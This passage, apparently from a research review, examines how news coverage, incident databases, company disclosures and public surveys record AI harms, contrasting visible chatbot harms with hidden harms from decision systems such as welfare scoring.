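In a follow-up, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same three researchers (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined national and political differences in 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. They sorted the articles into seven categories from a risk catalogue compiled at MIT, and GPT-4o agreed with human coders much more closely than in the earlier study. Socioeconomic and environmental harm came first in the United States and South Africa, while misuse by malicious actors came first in Britain, India, Australia and Israel. The figures are less reliable for countries with few articles. South Africa contributed 206, and 72% of those came from one outlet, the *Daily Maverick*.

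The new categories do not isolate decision systems either, since "discrimination and toxicity" covers both unfair treatment by software and offensive chatbot replies. Among US outlets, those on the right gave this category the most space, with 36% of their articles against 25% on the left. The examples suggest that this gap does not reflect greater attention to biased decision systems. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's answers favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on hateful chatbot replies, but also on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a facial recognition match that led police to wrongly arrest a pregnant woman for carjacking.

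So an outlet's politics can affect which kind of system it treats as the problem. This complicates the idea that visibility determines which harms get reported, because left- and right-leaning editors had access to the same screenshots. These are only examples, though, and Allaham and colleagues did not count the articles of each kind.

The least-covered category in the six countries was "human-computer interaction", at 9% of articles. It includes emotional dependence on chatbots and unsafe reliance on their advice. These harms usually happen in private conversations, so low coverage is expected if the press reports visible harms more often. But the researchers stopped collecting articles in October 2024, and coverage of these harms may have grown since.

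### Coverage before ChatGPT

AI news regularly covered harms from decision systems before ChatGPT came out. In *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data*, Nguyen (2023) used a program to search 5,423 articles for listed words that signal particular risks. The articles were about AI or big data and appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between 2010 and 2021. Words for bias or discrimination appeared in 20.4% of the AI articles, words for surveillance in 20.0%, words for cybersecurity in 17.3%, and words for misinformation, the least common, in 8.3%.

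Nguyen also read 400 of the articles closely. Those on bias covered recruitment software that put women and minorities at a disadvantage and police cameras that raised fears of racial bias. Some suggested that AI could instead correct the prejudices of human recruiters. The depth varied widely, and many articles mentioned a risk only in passing. A word search counts a passing mention the same way as an investigation, and in about 15% of cases the words had no direct connection with AI or big data. Nguyen's figures therefore show that readers of these four outlets often came across the subject, but they don't measure how much readers learned about it.

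*Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021) compares news coverage of machines people can see with coverage of software they can't. In a random sample of Austrian news from 1991 to 2018, 1,176 articles dealt with automation. Of these, 56.6% were about robots and 9.7% were about algorithms. Yet 61.4% of the articles on algorithms mentioned a risk, compared with 31.8% of those on robots. Articles on algorithms were also about five times as likely to hold someone responsible for a problem or its solution.

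Robots received more coverage than algorithms, which fits the visibility claim because robots are easier to photograph. The tone fits less well, because journalists writing about algorithms were unusually critical. Even so, the percentages imply about 70 articles on the risks of algorithms and 212 on the risks of robots, so an Austrian reader would still have seen three times as many warnings about robots. "Algorithms" here also includes the software that ranks social media posts, so not all of these 70 articles are about decision systems.

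Chatbot scandals also predate ChatGPT. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after it began posting hateful messages on Twitter. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues (2019), whose work Brantner and Saurwein summarise, found that international news coverage blamed Twitter users more than twice as often as it blamed Microsoft. A harm can be easy to see even when responsibility for it is unclear. Screenshots of Tay's posts did not show who had decided to release it or how Microsoft had tested it.

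### Whether attention has shifted to generative AI

These studies do not establish a trend, because they used different methods and covered different outlets. Nguyen counted words and found terms for bias in 20.4% of AI articles before ChatGPT. Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify summaries of harms in articles from 2022 to 2024. They found discrimination in 13% of the articles that described a negative effect, or about 5% of all 42,853 articles. The difference in methods could account for the entire drop. The later sample includes eleven months before ChatGPT's release, but Allaham and colleagues did not compare those months with the ones that followed.

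Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, come closest to describing a change in coverage. They used software to find groups of words that tend to occur together in 836 English and 826 Spanish articles from 2019 to 2024, then read representative articles. In their account, earlier coverage of big data centred on privacy and surveillance, with the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data as the main example. Coverage of AI added fears of fabricated images, misinformation and human extinction. They also noticed that much of the English-language coverage treated AI as a business story about investment and competition, often drawing on press releases.

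Their account is plausible, but they did not measure how the share of each subject changed from year to year. They took at most 100 articles from each outlet, and the search engines they used for the Spanish articles favoured recent stories about ChatGPT. This sample can show what kinds of story exist, but not how common each was in a given year. They also started from the mass collection of personal data, which only partly overlaps with decision systems. A company can track people without scoring them, and a welfare office can score claimants using only its own files.

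None of these studies measures a shift in news coverage from decision systems to generative AI. To measure one, researchers would have to apply the same categories to the same outlets before and after November 2022, with a separate category for decision systems. They would also have to report the number of articles as well as the share. If a newspaper ran 20 stories on decision systems among 100 on AI in 2021, and 50 among 1,000 in 2023, the share would fall from 20% to 5% even though the number of stories more than doubled. Researchers need the number of articles, which is still missing, to tell whether chatbots crowd out decision systems or bring them extra attention.

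### Hidden harms that journalists found

Counting articles also undervalues some of the most important reporting on AI, because a year-long investigation counts the same as a rewritten press release. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative journalists with helping to expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the problems of COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They add that scholars first developed the idea of "algorithmic accountability" from such investigations.

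In these cases journalists chose a system, asked for documents or data and tested what it did, rather than waiting for someone to send them a screenshot. This is closer to a police patrol than to a fire alarm. Journalists are also independent of the companies and agencies they investigate, so they can publish findings that an internal review might leave out. The press therefore helps make hidden harms visible, even if most of its daily output follows what is already easy to see.

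A newsroom that needs months of work and some luck to investigate one system, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam, will examine very few, and editors will probably choose the ones they already suspect. The harms that journalists have found are therefore poor evidence of how many remain in systems nobody has looked at.

### A test for panic

Some critics of chatbot coverage would go further and call it a moral panic, meaning a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested this in the Netherlands in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*. They collected 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and surveyed the same group of adults four times over that period, with 1,212 usable responses in the first round and 750 in the last. They reasoned that in a panic, coverage should grow and become more negative, the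 public should become more worried, and the people who saw the most negative coverage should worry most.

Almost none of this happened. Coverage rose, then declined. Its overall tone stayed about the same, and the share of negative sentences about ChatGPT fell. Respondents came to expect a slightly smaller and slightly more positive effect on society.

The researchers estimated each person's exposure to ChatGPT coverage from how often they read each outlet and how much that outlet had published on ChatGPT in the four weeks before the survey. People with more exposure were more likely to hear of ChatGPT for the first time between surveys. A statistical model predicted that 54% of fairly heavily exposed people would do so, compared with 45% of lightly exposed people. But exposure to negative articles had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would be good or bad for society.

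This is evidence against the idea that chatbot coverage spreads fear. It fits the older, more modest idea of agenda-setting, that the news influences what people think about more than what they conclude. But it doesn't show that attention matched impact. More than 2,000 articles in ten months is a lot for one product, and Dubèl and colleagues had no comparable figure for decision systems. Their software also measured the tone of sentences about ChatGPT, so a calm report of a dangerous reply might have counted as neutral. And the study covers only 2023, before families in the United States began suing chatbot companies over the deaths of their children.

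### Whether Congress follows

Coverage matters for oversight mainly if it affects what lawmakers do. Schiff tested part of this link using about 4.9 million public tweets on AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 AI tweets by members of the US Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He used text analysis to find three ways of presenting AI: as a source of economic innovation, as a contest with countries such as China, and as an ethical problem. The ethical category includes bias, inequality, safety, transparency and human rights, so it would cover most complaints about decision systems.

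He then looked at which group moved first. The basic idea is to forecast how much Congress will tweet about AI from how much it tweeted before, and then to add the public's earlier tweets. If the forecast improves, public attention "leads" that of Congress. One of his two methods, vector autoregression, does this for several groups at once, testing whether the public, Congress and the newspaper each lead the others.

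A lead of this kind does not prove influence. Suppose a company unveils a striking new system on Monday, thousands of people tweet about it that day, and a senator's office tweets about it on Thursday. The public's tweets would help to predict the senator's even if nobody in the office had read them. Schiff accepts that his methods can offer only limited evidence of causation.

He found that public attention to AI led congressional attention, and that this was the strongest link among the three groups. This is a little surprising, since an earlier study he cites, covering 100 policy topics, found that the public did not lead Congress's priorities. His finding also gives only modest support to the view that newspapers set the agenda for lawmakers. Newspapers may still have had an indirect effect, because people often tweet about what they have read. He also used only one newspaper, which is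 a narrow measure of the news.

The public's tweets about AI in general or its economics led Congress, but tweets about ethics did not have the same effect. Members of Congress appear to have been least responsive to the public on ethics, which includes concerns about wrongful scores and biased decisions.

A less gloomy explanation is that members of Congress may already have been hearing about AI ethics from experts and campaign groups, since Schiff found ethics in 28% of congressional tweets on AI but only 5% of public ones. Members also posted only 413 tweets on ethics in three years, or about one every two and a half days, so a real but small public influence would be hard to detect.

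All the tweets date from before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had received chatbot replies they could complain about, and Schiff says his results can't settle what happened in the 2020s. Tweets are also limited evidence of policymaking, since a member of Congress can post one in a minute but needs a workable draft and enough votes to pass a bill.

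## Incident databases: which harms get recorded

Researchers who want to count AI harms, rather than articles about them, usually use incident databases. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project launched in 2020, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Since both rely mostly on the news, a harm that no journalist reports will rarely appear in either.

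### How the two databases count

The founders of the AI Incident Database took aviation as their model because shared accident records helped make flying much safer. But Richards, Benn and Zilka explain in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that specialist investigators write the aviation records, while the AI database relies on what others have already published. Contributors send in links, mostly to news articles. Human editors then decide whether each one describes an alleged harm or near miss involving AI, and group articles about the same event.

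By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles about incidents they come across in their reading, rather than searching for incidents. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues about searching for more articles on an incident until new articles added nothing or time ran out.

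The OECD monitor is largely automated. A news-tracking platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident (AI has led to harm), a hazard (AI could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated news. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

The monitor's larger total doesn't mean it has found six times as many harms. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a report of a lawsuit months after a death may be counted as a second incident. Its models also fail to filter out some articles about general trends. The AI Incident Database can undercount, because its editors sometimes put hundreds of related cases under one title. A single "incident" can therefore be anything from a chatbot's rude reply to a wave of scams.

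### Six filters

A harm has to pass through the six filters of Mengesha and colleagues in order, and it can drop out at any of them. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. A rejected borrower knows that she didn't get the loan, but she can't see the pattern across postcodes (detection). She may blame her income rather than software (attribution). The lender may keep no record of how the model produced the score (recording), and she has little reason to call a journalist (disclosure). If a local newspaper does cover the story, a contributor who reads only English will probably miss it (capture). Finally, the editors must agree that it meets their definition of an incident (scope). In the example, the lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

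Individual filters can be strict. Research cited by Mengesha and colleagues, based on surveys between 2005 and 2017, suggests that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a type of US consumer organisation. Those victims could at least have noticed that they had lost money, while many people with a wrong risk score could not have noticed the error.

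Even after a harm enters a database, it can be hard to identify the AI model involved. In *AI Data Transparency*, Worth, Snaith and colleagues (2024) examined 135 incidents from 2022 to early 2024 whose reports mentioned data. After removing duplicates and unclear cases, they had 54 AI systems and could not identify the underlying model in 29. These were most often driving software, facial recognition and recommendation systems, while the 25 with identifiable models were most often chatbots and image generators. The sample is small and the researchers used only public documents, but the pattern suggests that outsiders can identify a system's model more easily when its output is visible.

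Whether a database records a harm depends partly on what a few people find interesting. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to locate gunfire, and noted that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. A few determined editors can therefore make a little-known system look prominent, while a lack of interest can keep other systems out of the database.

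The pass rates of the filters multiply, so moderate differences at each stage can produce a huge difference at the end. The figures in this table are invented. They start with 1,000 harms that are easy to share and 10,000 hidden ones, and every harm that reaches the last filter is assumed to pass it.

| Filter | Share of shareable harms that pass | Left of 1,000 | Share of hidden harms that pass | Left of 10,000 |
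|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.90 | 900 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| Attribution | 0.95 | 855 | 0.30 | 600 |
| Recording | 0.95 | 812 | 0.50 | 300 |
| Disclosure | 0.80 | 650 | 0.10 | 30 |
| Capture | 0.80 | 520 | 0.30 | 9 |
| Scope | 1.00 | 520 | 1.00 | 9 |

The database contains 520 records of shareable harms and nine of hidden ones, even though hidden harms are ten times as common. Estimating the ratio between them from these records would give an answer that is wrong by a factor of nearly 580.

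Fixing one filter doesn't help much. If a new law required agencies to tell people when software had scored them, and attribution rose from 0.3 to 0.9, the nine records would become 27. An audit that detected, attributed and recorded every hidden harm would raise the number to 300, even if disclosure and capture did not improve. Nobody has measured the pass rates for most AI harms, so the example shows how large the distortion could be, but it may be much smaller.

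### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many chatbot harms the databases miss. They focused on the number of conversations in which a US user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, a language model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

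No company or agency publishes the number of people in the United States who use chatbots each week. The estimate starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, applies an assumed US share of 18%, and scales up the result to include other chatbots, based on ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gives about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

They then applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent in a given week. This gives about 51,000 conversations a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end. The yearly totals, which measure exposure, were about 4 million and 12 million.

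They estimated the harmful share from OpenAI's comparisons of how its models replied in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. By their estimate, 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, after OpenAI had updated its models.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
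| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |

Total harm grew by a factor of 1.7 while the number of conversations grew by a factor of 3. Dividing 1.7 by 3 gives about 0.57, so a conversation in 2025 was a little over half as likely to be harmful as one in 2024. (The paper inverts the division as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is close to the correct one.) Total harm still rose because the number of conversations grew faster than the harm per conversation fell.

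The totals depend heavily on the 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025 and which the estimate applies to every chatbot throughout both years. The improvement per conversation depends on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, which the estimate extends to competitors. The 0.15% figure does not affect this improvement because it appears in both the harm and the exposure and cancels out. By May 2026 Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. OpenAI assessed replies in conversations it considered challenging, so applying the same failure rates to all conversations about suicide probably overstates the harm.

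Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of about two and each exposure estimate by a factor of about 1.5. It gave 59% weight to exposure having risen while harm per conversation fell, and about 10% to both having risen. For the remaining 32%, the direction was too uncertain to call. These results are reasonable support for an improvement, but far from proof.

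Even if the estimate for 2025 is ten times too high, the database misses nearly all of these conversations. Twelve entries for 4 million harmful conversations is one entry for about every 330,000. Only six of the entries describe individual people. Three report safety tests, and three are general accounts, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its users.

The estimate implies that chatbot harms are heavily undercounted too, despite the attention chatbots get. The database isn't necessarily missing deaths on the same scale, because most bad replies presumably don't lead to an injury, and the news mainly covers those that might have.

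### Lower bounds and trends

The number of records equals exposure, multiplied by harm per exposure, multiplied by the share of harms that gets recorded. Between 2024 and 2025, the self-harm entries rose sixfold. If the estimates are right, exposure tripled and harm per conversation fell to 0.57 of its earlier level, so the recorded share must have risen about three and a half times. Total harm would then have risen about 1.7 times, far less than the number of entries. Anyone who took the rise in entries as a sign that chatbots were becoming more dangerous per conversation would have been misled.

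Counts are most useful as a lower bound, since there must be at least as many harms as there are genuine, separate cases on record. Even for this purpose, duplicates and general accounts have to be removed first. When Mengesha and colleagues did this for the OECD monitor's matching entries on self-harm, the eight entries for 2024 were reduced to one case and the 77 for 2025 to three. Many entries also describe allegations that no court has tested.

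Counts can reveal a trend if the filters stay about the same from year to year, because the unrecorded share then cancels out. Trends are much more reliable when a regulator requires reports, as the US does for certain crashes involving self-driving vehicles. The regulator received 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Most AI has no such reporting requirement, and the few existing rules, including those for frontier developers, don't require anyone to publish the reports.

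Recent years also look better than they should, because harms take time to surface. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged records from the two databases and a third, hand-edited catalogue, AIAAIC, which left 9,001 distinct incidents between 2016 and September 2026. Where they knew both dates, the date in the database came a median of 117 days after the harm began, and more than 485 days after in a quarter of cases. This is a rough measure of detection lag, but it leaves out harms that nobody has recorded yet, so the typical lag is probably longer.

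Incident counts can't show whether one kind of harm is worse or more common than another, because the filters differ so much between kinds. Mengesha and colleagues also found six entries for wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition in 2022 and six in 2024. They declined to estimate a trend because nobody systematically counts facial recognition searches by state and local police, who carry out most of them. For chatbots, a single figure from OpenAI gave a rough idea of how much the database misses. Without a comparable figure for facial recognition, no one can say which of the two harms the database misses more often.

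None of these studies gives the yearly shares of generative AI and decision systems either. Like the news studies, they sort by harm more than by kind of system, so researchers would have to re-sort the individual records by system to calculate those shares.

### Which harms dominate the records

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by hand. Most harmed someone other than the user, such as a person whose face appeared in a fake video. Malicious use was the most common cause, contributing to 198 incidents, most of which involved deepfakes. False statements by chatbots contributed to 56 incidents and were the most frequent cause of harm to users.

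Li and colleagues discuss an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found the reverse. Most harms were unintentional and fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues think generative AI causes a different pattern of harm, which is plausible because image generators make it easy to harm a stranger on purpose. But the earlier analysis used language models to classify the incidents, which may explain some of the difference.

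Reporting bias may also contribute. Li and colleagues warn that the databases may contain too many deepfakes, because these are sensational and easy to understand. They also coded the worst plausible outcome when a report didn't say whether harm had occurred. Hoffmann suspects that the AI Incident Database under-represents cases in which software does damage because of where an organisation deploys it, without error or ill intent. Many harms from decision systems would fit that description.

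Records about children show a similar bias towards visible harms. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents affecting people under 18, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor. Sexualisation was the most common harm to individual children (316 incidents), followed by sexual exploitation (131). Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. Jiao and colleagues say this ranking reflects what reaches the public and doesn't show that sexualisation is more common than dependency, which develops in private and rarely produces an event to report. Children also suffer when their parents lose income or benefits, but financial or material harm was the main individual harm in only nine incidents.

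The people who sorted these incidents agreed fairly well on the type of harm, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.67 on the cause, so the counts of harms are a little more trustworthy than the explanations for them. Both scores are below the 0.80 that researchers usually want before drawing firm conclusions.

An incident can be recorded in a database without anyone responsible responding to it. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors began in 2023 to tag official responses from the companies or agencies involved. They had tagged 163 reports, but only five were direct official statements by a developer or an organisation using the system. Most of the others described actions by victims, campaigners and politicians, or quoted a spokesperson whom a journalist had contacted.

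Deepfakes from unknown sources attracted a disproportionate share of these wider reactions. Incidents with no known developer or user organisation, four-fifths of which involved deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a tagged response. In one case, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly shared fake nude images of their classmates. Parents organised meetings, the police investigated and legislators called for new laws, although the police never recovered an image.

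To react to the Westfield case, people only needed to understand what had happened and who had suffered, without seeing an output. This favours a broader view of visibility, in which a harm that people can easily describe may spread almost as well as one they can photograph. But the comparison of responses is tentative, because the editors tagged few incidents and a handful of contributors decided how many articles to collect about each.

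### What companies tell investors

Allmendinger and colleagues used the incident records to test whether companies warn about the harms their AI causes. Companies listed on US stock markets must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They used language models to sort both the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples against a human's labels. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the harm. In half of these cases, the company never mentioned that type of risk in its reports.

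In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search software cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned in its reports of the risk of harmful chatbot content, but not of damage to the supply of reliable information. Across all companies, the reports covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but only 2% of those that damaged public information, democracy or the balance of power in society.

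Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money, which explains this pattern better than public visibility does. Political deepfakes and propaganda are highly visible, yet company reports left out 62 of the 64 incidents in the category that includes them. Amazon's annual reports also didn't mention any AI harm before or after a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent and put 24 workers in hospital. But the researchers did not measure the financial costs of incidents, so they can't rule out that some companies faced a serious financial risk and failed to disclose it.

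Companies' disclosures have also followed general interest in AI more closely than their own AI incidents. The share of companies that warned of any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Of the 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Companies seem to have added these warnings because public discussion of AI had surged, as one would expect if attention in one arena spreads to others.

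The warnings are often vague. Under the study's loose criteria, a general statement that AI may produce inaccurate content could count as a warning about a particular chatbot failure, so the true rate of useful disclosure is lower than half. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

These reports can't fill the gap in the record of decision systems. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC, and a public body such as Rotterdam's welfare office has no shareholders to warn. Companies that only used someone else's AI had warned of the relevant risk in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that only supplied it. An employer that buys hiring software is therefore less likely to mention the danger than the firm that sold it, even though the employer rejects the applicants.

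## Surveys and experiments: what people know and worry about

Incident databases depend on someone reporting a harm, whereas survey researchers choose whom to ask. But respondents can only tell researchers about what they know, and most people in Britain have never heard of AI being used to assess benefit claims.

### Who has heard of which systems

Two UK research institutes, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents about eight uses of AI in October and November 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports that 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 24% had heard of AI that predicts whether someone will repay a loan. The survey did not cover recruitment. The table shows the answers for four other uses.

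| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Think it beneficial | Are concerned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |

Welfare assessment comes last for awareness, which fits the visibility claim, but other answers fit it less well. Nearly everyone has heard of police facial recognition, even though it is a decision system that scores how closely a face matches those on a list. Only a quarter of people have heard of mental health chatbots, whose replies anyone could photograph, and only 24% have heard of robotic care assistants, which are even easier to photograph. The researchers note that the best-known uses are the ones that often feature in the media. Awareness seems to follow publicity, which a system can get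 without producing visible outputs.

The survey asked about personal experience only for language models, which 40% had used, and mental health chatbots, which 7% had used. The researchers left out the other uses because people would probably struggle to say whether, for example, AI had helped decide their loan application. The same problem affects the survey's figures on harm. Around six in ten people said they had come across false information, financial fraud or deepfakes created with AI. Someone whose benefits stopped because of a wrong score could have reported it only if she knew about the score.

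Concern about a use of AI can be high even when awareness of it is low. Concern about AI in welfare assessment rose from 44% in the 2022/23 survey to 59% in the later one, while awareness hardly changed. The two surveys questioned different people, and only the later one included Northern Ireland, so the size of the rise is uncertain. General unease about AI seems to have grown more slowly. King's College London found that the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026.

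After a researcher describes the systems to them, more people worry about welfare assessment than about police facial recognition, which they know far better. Another British study, Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition*, similarly found that people disliked the idea of AI assessing benefits or marking exams without human oversight, though they were most uncomfortable with fake content featuring famous people and with AI that filters what they see.

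These are prompted answers. In their 1968 study of voters, McCombs and Shaw let people name the problems themselves, which comes closer to measuring an agenda. A person who has never heard of welfare scoring can't name it as a problem, even if she would dislike it once she knew about it.

National averages also hide the views of the people most at risk. Police facial recognition concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of respondents overall. The survey included only 198 Black respondents, but the gap is large.

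### Judging which dangers are common

Psychologists were studying whether people's worries are out of proportion to the risks long before chatbots were widely used. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues showed students and members of a women's civic group pairs drawn from 41 causes of death and asked which killed more Americans, and by how much. In another experiment, they gave people the true figure for one cause, such as 50,000 road deaths a year, and asked them to estimate the figures for the others.

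People got the rough order of causes of death right, but they made some large errors. They judged that accidents killed about as many people as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They judged murder about as deadly as strokes, which killed about 11 times as many people, and tended to rank tornadoes above asthma, which killed about 20 times as many.

People also overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Noisy guesses tend to produce this pattern on any subject, so it is weak evidence for an effect of vivid news. Better evidence is that people gave higher figures for dramatic causes than for other causes with similar death tolls.

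Barbara Combs and Slovic then checked whether newspapers had the same bias, in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979). They went through two local papers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, for alternate months of a year. The papers ran more than three times as many articles about fatal accidents as about deaths from disease. They also ran about three times as many about murders as about disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people as murder did. The number of deaths the papers reported from each cause correlated at about 0.7 with the 1978 estimates. When Combs and Slovic held the true death toll constant, the correlation rose to 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other.

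So the public and the press made similar mistakes, but this doesn't show that newspapers caused the public's mistakes. McCombs and Shaw's correlation doesn't establish causation either.

Later work gives the media a smaller role. Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Florian Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, tested several explanations on students. The number of cases students could recall among their own relatives, friends and acquaintances best predicted their judgements. What they had come across in the media played almost no part.

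For AI, the two explanations mostly have the same implications. Chatbots are in the news, and many people also use one or know someone who does. Few people have read about welfare scoring, and someone whose friend lost benefits may not know that software flagged the friend. But the explanations suggest different remedies. If coverage drives people's judgements, more reporting on welfare scoring should raise concern. If personal contact drives them, telling claimants when software has scored them might raise concern more, because their friends and relatives would then hear about it.

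All these experiments rely on death records for the correct answers. There is no such register for AI harms, so nobody can calculate how far the public overestimates chatbot harms or underestimates other AI harms.

### One victim or many

The public often learns of a chatbot scandal through a name, a face and a transcript, but may learn of the harm from a scoring system as a percentage. The best-known experiment on this difference appears in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic. They paid people $5 to fill in an unrelated questionnaire, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some people read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger. Others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans.

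Those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. The researchers told another group about this tendency before asking for money. This lowered the average gift to Rokia to $1.36 but left the average gift in response to the statistics about the same, at $1.26. In a further experiment, people who saw both Rokia's story and the statistics gave $1.43, compared with $2.38 for the story alone.

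The identifiable victim effect has not held up well. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of only 0.05. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated two of the 2007 experiments with 1,004 people and found no difference between the girl and the statistics. The donations were hypothetical, so the original result might still hold when people give real money, but it's too shaky to support much of an argument about AI.

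In any case, decision systems can have identifiable victims too, such as Imane in Rotterdam.

### The distraction argument

The best-known complaint about misplaced attention to AI is that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from current harm. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites similar arguments from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, the philosopher David Thorstad and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. Kaltheuner wanted attention on known problems such as biased outputs and lost privacy. Britain's House of Lords has warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

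Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument that talk of human extinction draws effort away from AI's present harms. It is supposed to do this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates while they press for self-regulation, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

The argument is weakest on cause and effect. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. And although executives signed a prominent 2023 statement on extinction risk, so did many academics and members of civil society groups who had no such commercial interest. These objections show that the argument lacks evidence,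 but they don't show that it is false.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

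As intended, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower the ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

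One result does hint at distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the second result may have been due to chance.

Other research suggests that people take nearby harms seriously. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that public concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, while campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long.

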